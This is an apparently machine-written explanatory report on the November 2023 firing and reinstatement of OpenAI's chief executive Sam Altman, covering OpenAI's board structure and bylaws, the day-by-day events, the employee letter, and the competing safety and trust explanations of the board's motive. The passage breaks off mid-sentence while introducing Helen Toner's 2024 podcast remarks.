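# Wired's Coverage of Sam Altman's Firing and Reinstatement at OpenAI in November 2023

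## How OpenAI's board could fire its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Five days later, after most of the staff had threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered to hire them, Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. There have since been two competing explanations of the board's motive. The safety explanation is that the directors fired Altman because he was developing or selling AI too fast to be safe, while the trust explanation is that they could not rely on what he told them.

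Wired, an American magazine and website that has covered technology and its social effects since 1993, followed the crisis closely. This report describes the contents of Wired's articles only where independent sources report them, and otherwise gives just the headline, author and date. Wired's own pages were not consulted.

The corporate structure that OpenAI had built up over eight years allowed four board members, none of them an investor, to dismiss the head of a company worth about $80 billion.

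### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation, which has no shareholders. Its founding papers, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities, irrevocably dedicate its property to charitable purposes and rule out private gain for any person.

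OpenAI's aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Its charter, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* used a stricter definition, AI that can perform any task a human can. The definition mattered to Microsoft because, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, its licence covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's directors alone decided when the company had reached it.

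The founders pledged $1 billion and, according to the BBC, expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first years. By OpenAI's count, only about $130 million arrived, and the computing power needed to train large models cost far more than expected. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a subsidiary in March 2019, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which for the first round was 100 times the sum invested. Somebody who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

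The nonprofit, whose legal name was OpenAI, Inc., controlled the company as the general partner in a limited partnership. Investors and employees were limited partners, who share in the returns but do not manage the business. They also signed papers accepting that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

By 2023 the chain had grown longer. The directors of the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the capped-profit company, by then OpenAI Global, LLC. Most of OpenAI Global belonged to a holding company in which employees and investors had interests, and Microsoft owned a minority stake. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019 and about $13 billion in total by the time of the firing but, as Confino (2023) noted in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, it had no board seats.

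In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and the directors appoint the chief executive, so shareholders who dislike a dismissal can replace the directors who ordered it. OpenAI's investors had bought into a company controlled by the charity, whose directors elected one another, so the investors had no vote on the directors or the chief executive. OpenAI had been open with investors about this. Its *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an agreement with investors dated that April, opens with a boxed notice that puts the mission above any obligation to generate a profit and adds that the company "may never make a profit".

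### From nine directors to six

Six people sat on the nonprofit board in November 2023. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, the chairman and president; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre in Washington, who had fallen out with Altman that autumn over a paper she had co-written.

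Toner had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes the risk of an AI catastrophe, which is why coverage of the firing mentioned effective altruism so often. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had already joined OpenAI's board by 2017.

The board had been larger at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, announced in March that he was leaving. His venture capital firm was backing companies that paid for OpenAI's tools, and Malay Mail (2023) quoted him as wanting to "proactively put to rest" any problems this might cause. But Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Altman had asked him to go and had been adamant about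 it. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, also left in March. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists her reasons as unknown. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, left after entering the presidential race. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) noted in July that he was the third director to leave that year.

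Semafor counted nine directors before these exits and six after them. The Economist put the board at six in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with three departures in 2023 that left six. A majority is five on a board of nine or eight, so Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner would have been one vote short. The second departure, that of Zilis, gave them a majority by reducing the board to seven, where four votes are enough. Hurd's exit did not change the threshold, but it removed one more person who might have talked a colleague out of the plan.

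Altman seems to have seen the danger, or at least that the board was short of members. He had been trying for months to add directors, according to Semafor's sources. Two new allies would have brought the board back to eight and the number of votes needed to fire him back to five. But sitting directors elected new ones by majority vote, so on a board of six any three could block a candidate.

### Four votes out of six

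Wired covered how the board was able to fire Altman on 19 November 2023, two days after the firing, in Paresh Dave's article "How OpenAI's Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power to Fire Sam Altman". An encyclopedia entry on the episode cites the article for the claims that OpenAI's January 2016 bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting, and that the departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd made it possible for the remaining directors to remove Altman.

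The bylaws in OpenAI's registration papers bear out the first point, and their detail matters, because they set different rules for removing a director and for removing a chief executive. They treat the same people as two bodies. As the board, the directors run the corporation and appoint and dismiss its officers, including the chief executive. As the "members", a role that every director holds automatically, they elect and remove directors. (The certificate of incorporation filed alongside the bylaws provides that the corporation has no members at all, a mismatch the papers leave unexplained.)

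Suppose the four had tried to dismiss Altman simply as the board. A special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, Altman and Brockman included. The board could also act without a meeting, but only if all directors consented in writing, and Altman would hardly have signed. The members faced neither obstacle. They could act in writing, with no notice and no meeting, as soon as enough of them had signed to win a vote with everybody present. On a board of six, that meant four signatures. The 2016 text therefore allowed the following sequence:

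1. Four of the six members sign a document removing Altman and Brockman as directors. They need give no reason, and nobody has to tell either man beforehand.
2. Both men cease to be directors, and with that their membership ends too. The board now consists of the four.
3. The four, who can now supply the unanimous consent that the board needs to act without a meeting, remove Altman as chief executive, with or without cause.

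It is uncertain whether the directors followed this route exactly. Confino writes that Brockman was removed from the board shortly after Altman was fired, which suggests separate steps. The bylaws may also have changed since 2016. That version allows at most seven directors, but OpenAI's 2019 announcement lists eight, so the members had presumably amended at least that clause by then. The two men had almost no warning. Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call minutes before the public did. Brockman, who as chairman would normally have called any board meeting, wrote on X that he had not known about this one.

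Semafor wrote that weekend that it was unclear whether the vote had been unanimous. If the 2016 rule on removing directors still applied, it must have been, because removal required the votes of all four directors left after Altman and Brockman were excluded. Any one of them could have stopped the firing, including Sutskever, who had worked with Altman since the founding and changed sides within three days.

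### What the BBC and Fortune made of the structure

The BBC and Fortune, an American business magazine, explained the same arrangement to general readers in the days after the firing, and neither mentioned the bylaws. The BBC described a series of reasonable decisions that left OpenAI with an unsuitable board. The charity needed money and the hybrid structure supplied it, but nobody rebuilt the board to match as the cash "rolled in". Six directors was very few for a company of OpenAI's value, and some had little experience of the job. The BBC quoted Marissa Mayer, the former chief executive of Yahoo, who said the usual number was eight to fifteen. On the vote, it noted only that the board decided by majority, so four directors were enough.

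In the Fortune article *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired*, Mathews (2023) reported that venture firms such as Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global had no board seats and no control. She said the investment materials she had reviewed contained nothing like a "key man" clause, which protects investors if a named executive leaves. She also wrote that no director could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. However, the rule announced in 2019 let a minority of directors hold stakes, and barred those directors from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

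Both Fortune articles considered OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft as well as the board's formal control. Mathews quoted her colleague Jeremy Kahn, who argued that OpenAI had in effect given Microsoft control by taking most of its cash and computing power from the company, regardless of the formal documents. Confino noted that Microsoft could withhold the computing resources OpenAI's models ran on. These articles help explain the following days better than the BBC's account, which covers how the board could act but includes little about why its decision might not last.

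### Whether the structure failed

Before the outcome was known, Kahn wrote that if the board asked Altman to come back and then resigned, it would prove the structure a failure, because OpenAI would not have managed to raise billions from a large technology company while staying free of its control. That nearly happened, and many later writers also judged the structure a failure. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* declared hopes for the nonprofit structure "eviscerated". *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, says the episode showed the limits of the nonprofit approach and, so far as the dispute concerned existential risk, was a victory of "the capitalists over the catastrophists". Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional law, describes it as the first stress test of OpenAI's governance and says pressure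 from Microsoft forced the board out. That account is slightly oversimplified, because D'Angelo kept his seat and the staff pressed at least as hard as Microsoft did.

Others argue that the board did its job as the board of a charity. In Fortune, Aspan (2023) called the firing a rare reversal of the usual balance between purpose and profit. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* faults the press for focusing on Altman instead of the charity and its legal purposes. David Schizer, a law professor at Columbia University, supported the board's authority in May 2026, when he testified as an expert for the plaintiff in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, Schizer said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important duties, and that dismissal is appropriate if the board finds that the chief executive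 is not advancing the mission. Schizer was answering questions about assumed facts, so his testimony supports the board's right to act but doesn't establish whether it had good grounds.

Some of the blame may belong to the directors rather than the design. Witnesses at the same trial accused the board of following bad legal advice, but the experts cited in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

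The structure worked legally, as no investor could block the vote and it took effect at once. Its weakness was that the nonprofit depended on staff and computers its board did not control. The 2019 reorganisation had moved most of the staff into the capped-profit company and given them what OpenAI called "startup-like equity", so they had a financial reason to want the business to keep growing under Altman. Microsoft owned the computers. Denying investors a vote does not prevent employees from resigning or a supplier from offering to hire them, and the founders do not appear to have planned for either.

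OpenAI changed this structure in October 2025. As Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) observed, questions about governance had dogged Altman's fundraising since the firing, and he had sought to separate the business from the nonprofit entirely. He only partly succeeded. OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out the new arrangement, in which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and can replace its directors at any time. The business has become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated mission, and its investors' returns no longer have a cap. At the changeover, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of it and Microsoft roughly 27 per cent.

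Firing the chief executive has also become harder. In 2023 it took a simple majority of the nonprofit board, but it now takes two-thirds of the business's nonemployee directors, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a summary of Schizer's analysis for the court by the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks.

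## Five days of reporting, 17 to 22 November 2023

Sutskever told Altman he was fired at about noon San Francisco time on Friday 17 November. Altman had joined the video call from a hotel in Las Vegas, where he had gone for the Formula One race, and he asked how he could help. These details come from 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine's article on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Hao drew on more than 300 interviews for the book.

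The board gave its public explanation in one sentence of the announcement from OpenAI (2023). Besides the charge about Altman's candour, the directors said only that they had followed a "deliberative review process" and that his conduct had hindered their work. They gave no example. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and expected a "seamless transition". Brockman was to give up the chairmanship but keep his job. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, resigned too. Wired covered the dismissal in Will Knight's "OpenAI Ousts CEO Sam Altman".

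Microsoft executives learned of the firing about a minute before everybody else. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that he had known nothing in advance and thought a director should have contacted him, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* also reported that he complained the directors would not give him clear answers afterwards. O'Brien (2023), writing for the Associated Press that Friday, quoted a Microsoft statement that the company "remains committed to Mira and their team", but privately it was preparing for OpenAI to break up. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella told the court that within 24 hours Microsoft had a backup plan under which it could absorb OpenAI's top executives and many of its staff.

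### The weekend talks

Wired published at least two more articles on Saturday 18 November. One was Knight's "Sam Altman's Sudden Exit Sends Shockwaves Through OpenAI and Beyond", which an encyclopedia entry on the episode cites for Altman's joke that the board should sue him if he were to "start going off". The other was "What Sam Altman's Firing Means for the Future of OpenAI" by Steven Levy, the magazine's editor at large. According to the same entry, both Levy and The New York Times compared the firing with Steve Jobs's removal from Apple in 1985.

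Altman and Jobs both lost a boardroom fight at a company they had helped to found. But Jobs did not return to Apple until 1997, whereas investors were working to bring Altman back on the day Levy's article appeared. That Saturday, The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him return, but had then let a deadline pass without completing the deal.

Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. The Day's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board members*, a Washington Post story, reports that employees came in to support him and waited for hours. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, was now planning to rehire him and Brockman. She and two other senior executives, Jason Kwon and Brad Lightcap, were pressing for a new board.

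The directors looked for another chief executive instead. Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly turned them down, and Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, refused to discuss a deal that might have merged the two companies. On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati, who had been interim chief executive for two days.

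Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Some outlets date the announcement to Sunday and others to Monday, because it came around midnight in California. Robison (2023) reported it in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* at 3.46 a.m. Eastern time on Monday, or 12.46 a.m. in San Francisco.

Nadella said in court of the offer, "We wanted to hang on to the band." He said he wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, and to stop the two men from starting their own company or going to Google or Musk's xAI.

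### The employee letter

By Monday morning, 20 November, hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed a letter to the board. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed it in full. The signers said the way the directors had fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board had "undermined our mission and company". They wrote that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests, and had negotiated in bad faith. They also accused the board of telling OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

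They made three demands:

1. All the current directors should resign.
2. The board should appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd had left OpenAI's board that summer.
3. The board should reinstate Altman and Brockman.

The second demand put the signers in an awkward position, since it asked people they had just called incompetent to choose their own successors.

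The signers wrote that if the board refused, they "may choose to resign" and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised a position to every OpenAI employee. Two sentences later they wrote more firmly that they "will take this step imminently". Microsoft's promise made the threat much more believable. Someone who joins a mass resignation normally risks losing their salary if the others back down, but each signer had a job waiting with the leaders they wanted to work for. Microsoft also offered to match their pay, as did Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce.

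The number of signatures rose quickly on Monday. Neowin reported nearly 500 from a staff of more than 700. In *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported more than 500 at 10.45 a.m. Eastern time. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times. Other accounts give 745, and either figure is about 97 per cent of the company.

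### Who had the letter first

News organisations differed on whom to credit for the letter. Neowin said it was posted on Wired, and the Jersey Evening Post based its story on Wired's report. CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* said that Kara Swisher, a veteran technology journalist, had posted it online first. Hetzner and Ivanova also credited her with posting it. The Guardian credited both Wired and Swisher with reporting it first.

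These credits are compatible if Swisher posted the text on social media at about the time Wired published its article. The two reports that relied on Wired gave a count of nearly or around 500, while the two that credited Swisher gave more than 500, so Wired may have worked from a slightly earlier copy. The small difference could also be due to rounding, and it doesn't establish who published first.

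### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever, who three days earlier had told Altman he was fired, also signed the letter. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X that Monday, adding that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do what he could to reunite it. By signing, he demanded his own resignation, although The Irish Times noted that he did not say he would leave the board. People familiar with the situation told the paper that staff had increasingly pressured him over the weekend.

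After Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still keep Altman out, because three votes were a majority on a board of four. But Sutskever was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI and the last co-founder on the board, so no one who had voted for the firing was left to defend it inside the company.

He did not withdraw the charge that Altman had misled the board, for which he had given the directors a dossier. He regretted his role and the harm to OpenAI, but he may still have believed the charge. Murati's position was similar. According to 中国企业家杂志, she had told the board about problems with Altman's management, yet she was the first to sign the letter calling for his return. In 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, she said that she had acted quickly because she thought the board's decision might break up the company, and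 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without her intervention.

The letter is good evidence of what the staff demanded and how many were willing to sign it, but not of why the board acted. The signers complained that nobody had shown them the grounds for the firing, so most of them could not judge whether those grounds were sound. Their account of the negotiations also comes from only one side and was written during the talks.

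The signatures also don't show why each employee signed. Some were loyal to Altman and some, like Murati, feared for the company. Many also stood to lose money, because the firing threatened a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

### The board holds out for a day

The directors stayed on at first despite the letter. On Monday night they were prepared to test whether employees would really quit, a person with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times. Analysts at New Street Research, quoted by CBS News, expected staff either to force the four directors out or to leave them "by themselves".

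Venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI were exploring legal action, and Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on Shear to quit. Customers were asking rivals such as Anthropic and Cohere about alternatives. Shear wrote on X that the directors who had appointed him had handled Altman's removal "very badly" and promised to hire an independent investigator who would report within 30 days. He also threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

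In interviews on Monday, Nadella said that he would back Altman whether Altman returned to OpenAI or worked at Microsoft, and that he could not say who would be running OpenAI the next morning. Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* that Nadella, who said "surprises are bad," also wanted changes to how OpenAI was governed.

Nadella had acted as mediator but was hardly neutral. Microsoft did well out of either result, and investors seemed to agree, since its shares rose more than 2 per cent that day to a record $378.82. The directors had no comparable alternative, because if the talks failed, they could have been left in control of a company with no staff.

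Late that evening Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume in the morning.

### The terms of Altman's return

OpenAI announced an agreement in principle at about 10 p.m. in San Francisco on Tuesday 21 November. It was already Wednesday on the east coast, where Gordon (2023) reported the news at 1.51 a.m. in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*. Accounts therefore differ on whether the crisis lasted four days or five.

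Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman would rejoin the company. Taylor would chair a new board of three, with D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, as the other members. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would leave the board. The initial board would then choose a permanent one of up to nine members, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in The Day.

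The staff got most of what they had asked for. They had wanted every director to resign, but D'Angelo stayed. They had suggested Taylor and Hurd for the board, and Taylor joined with Summers instead of Hurd. Altman and Brockman recovered their jobs but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an independent investigation that would include his own conduct. Altman had insisted more than once that everyone who voted against him should go, so these were real concessions. In Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023), a source familiar with the departing directors' thinking presented D'Angelo's seat as a gain for their side.

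Axios judged that the letter was the turning point. It reported that the directors had expected Altman to campaign for his return but had not foreseen how many employees would join him. The order of events fits that judgement, since the board rejected Altman on Sunday, before the letter, and accepted him on Tuesday, after it. But the threat of lawsuits and Shear's demand for evidence came in the same two days, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect was due to the letter. The staff never had to carry out their threat to move to Microsoft, so nobody knows how many would have gone. In a message OpenAI published after his return, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee.

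Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board and had some informal influence over who joined next. GeekWire reported from the 2026 trial that Nadella had objected to two possible directors because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors: Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had once sat on Amazon's board. He had also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who became a director in March 2024. Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board was free to ignore it.

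The investigation was the only part of the agreement that might have shown the public what the board's single sentence meant. Taylor and Summers oversaw it, and on 8 December Taylor announced that they had chosen two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The directors who had fired Altman had still not said publicly what he had failed to be candid about.

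## How the firing came to be explained as a clash over AI safety

The directors were silent about their reasons, so journalists looked for a motive, and many settled on a dispute over the dangers of AI. Two of Wired's headlines fit that pattern. On 22 November 2023, just after OpenAI announced Altman's return, the magazine published "Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse". Another article on the crisis was headlined "OpenAI's Boardroom Drama Could Mess Up Your Future". Someone who read only these headlines could easily conclude that the board had fired Altman to protect the public from a dangerous technology.

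Neither headline makes that claim. The first concerns fears after Altman's return, and the second concerns how the crisis might affect the reader. Editors usually write headlines, and do so to attract attention, so these two show how Wired presented the story but not what its reporters argued. A page on the discussion site Tildes, *Sam Altman’s second coming sparks new fears of the AI apocalypse* (2023), dates the first article to 22 November, and its automatically collected list of authors begins with Peter Guest and Morgan Meaker. Commenters there argued about whether AI companies can regulate themselves and whether Microsoft now controlled OpenAI. None of them discussed the board's motive, so the article may have had more to do with regulation than with the reasons for the firing.

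### The account of two camps

Charlie Warzel and Karen Hao, who was already working on her book about OpenAI, published the fullest early version of the safety explanation in The Atlantic. *A tale of two camps* (Goudarzi, 2023), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted their central claim that the firing was the culmination of a power struggle between OpenAI's "two ideological extremes". One group shared Silicon Valley's optimism about technology and wanted to sell products quickly, while the other feared that AI could destroy humanity and wanted to control it with extreme caution.

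Hao and Warzel thought the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had widened the split. One of their sources said the company could no longer present itself as an idealistic research lab once it had so many customers to serve. Altman and Brockman pushed for more products while Sutskever worried about the nonprofit's mission, and the release of GPT-4 frustrated staff who worked on safety. The division was older than ChatGPT. Altman had already written of "tribes" at OpenAI in a 2019 staff email.

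All this is good evidence that OpenAI was divided over safety. It is weaker evidence about why Altman was fired, because a company can be divided for years without dismissing its chief executive, and only four people voted. The New York Times offered more direct evidence when it reported that Sutskever, one of the four, was said to be alarmed by the technology's risks and to think Altman was neglecting them, but this account was second-hand and covered only one director.

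Willison (2023) recommended the Atlantic article in a blog post of 20 November, *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, and wrote that it "strongly supports the theory" that the firing came from disagreements over speed to market and cautious research.

By the end of the month, commentators were stating the explanation with more confidence. In *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), written for the Columbia Journalism Review, Mathew Ingram first attributed to "some observers" the view that Toner wanted to slow OpenAI down while Altman raised money to speed it up. A few paragraphs later he treated their quarrel as a small version of the argument dividing AI research, and he concluded that supporters of faster development had apparently won. He also quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who thought the drama "came from trying to slow down AI" and would instead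 accelerate it. Evans may have been right about the effect, but that would be poor evidence that the dispute began over the pace of AI development.

The account spread partly because the board had offered little other explanation. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* described how speculation and gossip filled the gap. The directors' views also made the account plausible. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a December New York Times reconstruction based on interviews with more than 25 people, described the directors as united by a concern that AI could become more intelligent than humans. The board had also chosen Shear, an outspoken advocate of developing AI slowly, as interim chief executive.

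The same reconstruction attributed to Toner a remark that employees had held against the whole board in their letter. On the Friday of the firing, the directors spoke by phone to about 15 executives. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors it could not be their duty to let the company die, and Toner replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Ingram interpreted the remark to mean that a destroyed OpenAI could not build a dangerous AI. But Toner's reported words don't mention danger. They also follow from the board's legal position, since a charity's directors owe their duty to its purpose, not to the survival of a company it controls.

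### The Q* report

The most dramatic version of the safety explanation appeared on 22 November in Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Two anonymous sources said that several researchers had sent the board a letter before the firing about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The letter was connected to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), in which a new model had solved grade-school math problems.

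Language models at the time predicted the next word statistically, and their answers to the same question could vary widely. An arithmetic problem has only one right answer, so researchers hoped that a model that could reliably solve such problems would be able to reason more generally. Some at OpenAI thought Q* might be a step towards AGI.

Reuters said its reporters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. Their sources described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances. An earlier version of the report, carried by The Jerusalem Post, did not specify those grievances. The later version came closer to the safety explanation by adding that they included concerns about selling advances before understanding the consequences. OpenAI's spokesperson said Murati's message to staff had only alerted them to press reports, without commenting on the reports' accuracy.

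9to5Mac noted that a source had told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* pointed out that this denial came from one source while Reuters had two, but that any of the reports could be true even if OpenAI had not made a breakthrough. OpenAI told The Atlantic that the researchers' concerns had not led to the board's actions. Two people familiar with the Q* project confirmed to the magazine that it existed but doubted it was important enough to cause alarm. Q* was therefore probably real, but there was little evidence that it led to the firing.

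Reuters also quoted Altman telling a summit in San Francisco that he had recently been in the room for a major advance, and added that the board fired him a day later. The timing does not look significant given The New York Times' chronology, in which Sutskever and the three outside directors had been discussing Altman for months and voted on the afternoon of 16 November, the same day as the speech.

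### Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, published "Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals". The paper examined how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable, according to the summary from CSET, Toner's research centre. Ingram described it more broadly, as a paper on the potential risks of AI research. A costly signal is a statement or action whose sender will lose money, reputation or political standing if they fail to honour it. The paper's case studies covered military AI, governments' commitments to democratic values in AI, and companies' releases of language models.

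The third case study compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a "system card" describing the risks of GPT-4, but the authors thought it was a less successful signal of commitment to safety because the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. Anthropic had given up possible revenue by holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similar product. The authors wrote that this delay had helped Anthropic avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

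The corner-cutting in that passage was mainly by OpenAI's competitors. The paper described how rivals such as Google had hurried products through their safety and ethics reviews to catch up. It also listed criticisms of OpenAI, including over copyright and the working conditions of people who labelled its data, but said the company had tested ChatGPT more lightly because it used a model already in wide circulation.

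Altman still objected. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, he called Toner and told her the paper "could cause problems". The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI's data collection at the time. Toner replied that the paper was merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board, which Altman accepted. He then emailed OpenAI's executives to say that he had reprimanded her and that they disagreed about how much damage she had done.

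The other directors cared more about what Altman reportedly did next. He called several of them and told them McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to people with knowledge of the conversations. When they asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection.

If the 2016 bylaws still applied, removing Toner would have required the votes of four of the six directors. A director who believed the claim about McCauley might have expected her, Altman and Brockman to vote for removal, leaving only one more vote to find. This is an inference from the voting rules, and no source reports that Altman was counting votes. But on so small a board, a false statement about one director's opinion would have been serious.

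The episode began with a paper comparing two companies' caution, but the directors' complaint was that Altman had misled them about McCauley, which fits the trust explanation much better than the safety one. He was free to dislike the paper, and even to ask openly for Toner's removal. Most of the other grievances in the same reconstruction also fit the trust explanation. Directors worried that Altman was not telling them all his plans for an AI chip project in the Middle East, and Sutskever believed he was disparaging the board to executives. The New York Times presented the crisis as a struggle between people alarmed by AI and people who saw a chance to profit from it, yet much of the conduct it described concerned honesty and office politics.

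### What insiders and investigators said

Evidence against the safety explanation was public before the Atlantic article appeared. On 18 November, the day after the firing, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed the text. Lightcap had spoken to the directors several times by then, but he also had customers to reassure and was soon pressing for a new board.

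Shear also issued a denial when he took over, writing that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was completely different. He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the directors had hired him to stop the company selling them. Some readers noticed the word "specific" and suspected he was leaving room for a more general disagreement. In a later interview he went further, saying he saw no significant difference between Altman and the board on how soon powerful AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. Shear had no stake in the original quarrel, but he also seems to have known little about it, since he demanded that the directors show him evidence of wrongdoing.

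Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) reported the trust explanation on 21 November, before Altman's return. A person familiar with the board's thinking said that no single incident or leap in AI capability had caused the firing. The directors had gradually come to doubt that Altman was fully candid, and they felt they could not ensure the safe development of AI if they could not trust what he said. When Toner announced her resignation from the board, she wrote that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

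The WilmerHale review, which Altman had accepted as part of the deal for his return, ended in March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, the lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. They found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from worry about the safety or security of products, "the pace of development", the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners.

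The lawyers who reviewed the firing concluded that the board's public statement had accurately recounted its reasons and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. They also found that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor told reporters that the old board "acted in good faith", O'Brien and Hadero reported for the Associated Press. Conduct that doesn't require dismissal may still justify it, though Fortune (2024) took the result to mean that the board should not have fired Altman.

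The summary also did not settle whether Altman had been dishonest, because a board can report its reasons accurately and still be mistaken about the facts. OpenAI published it in the same announcement that returned Altman to the board, and readers could not check it against the interviews or documents. On the narrower question of the board's motive, its account matches Toner's. She had no reason to help Altman's side, so the two accounts together are more persuasive than either alone.

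Toner gave examples in May 2024 on a podcast, *The TED AI Show*. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quoted her accusation that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright to the board. She said that:

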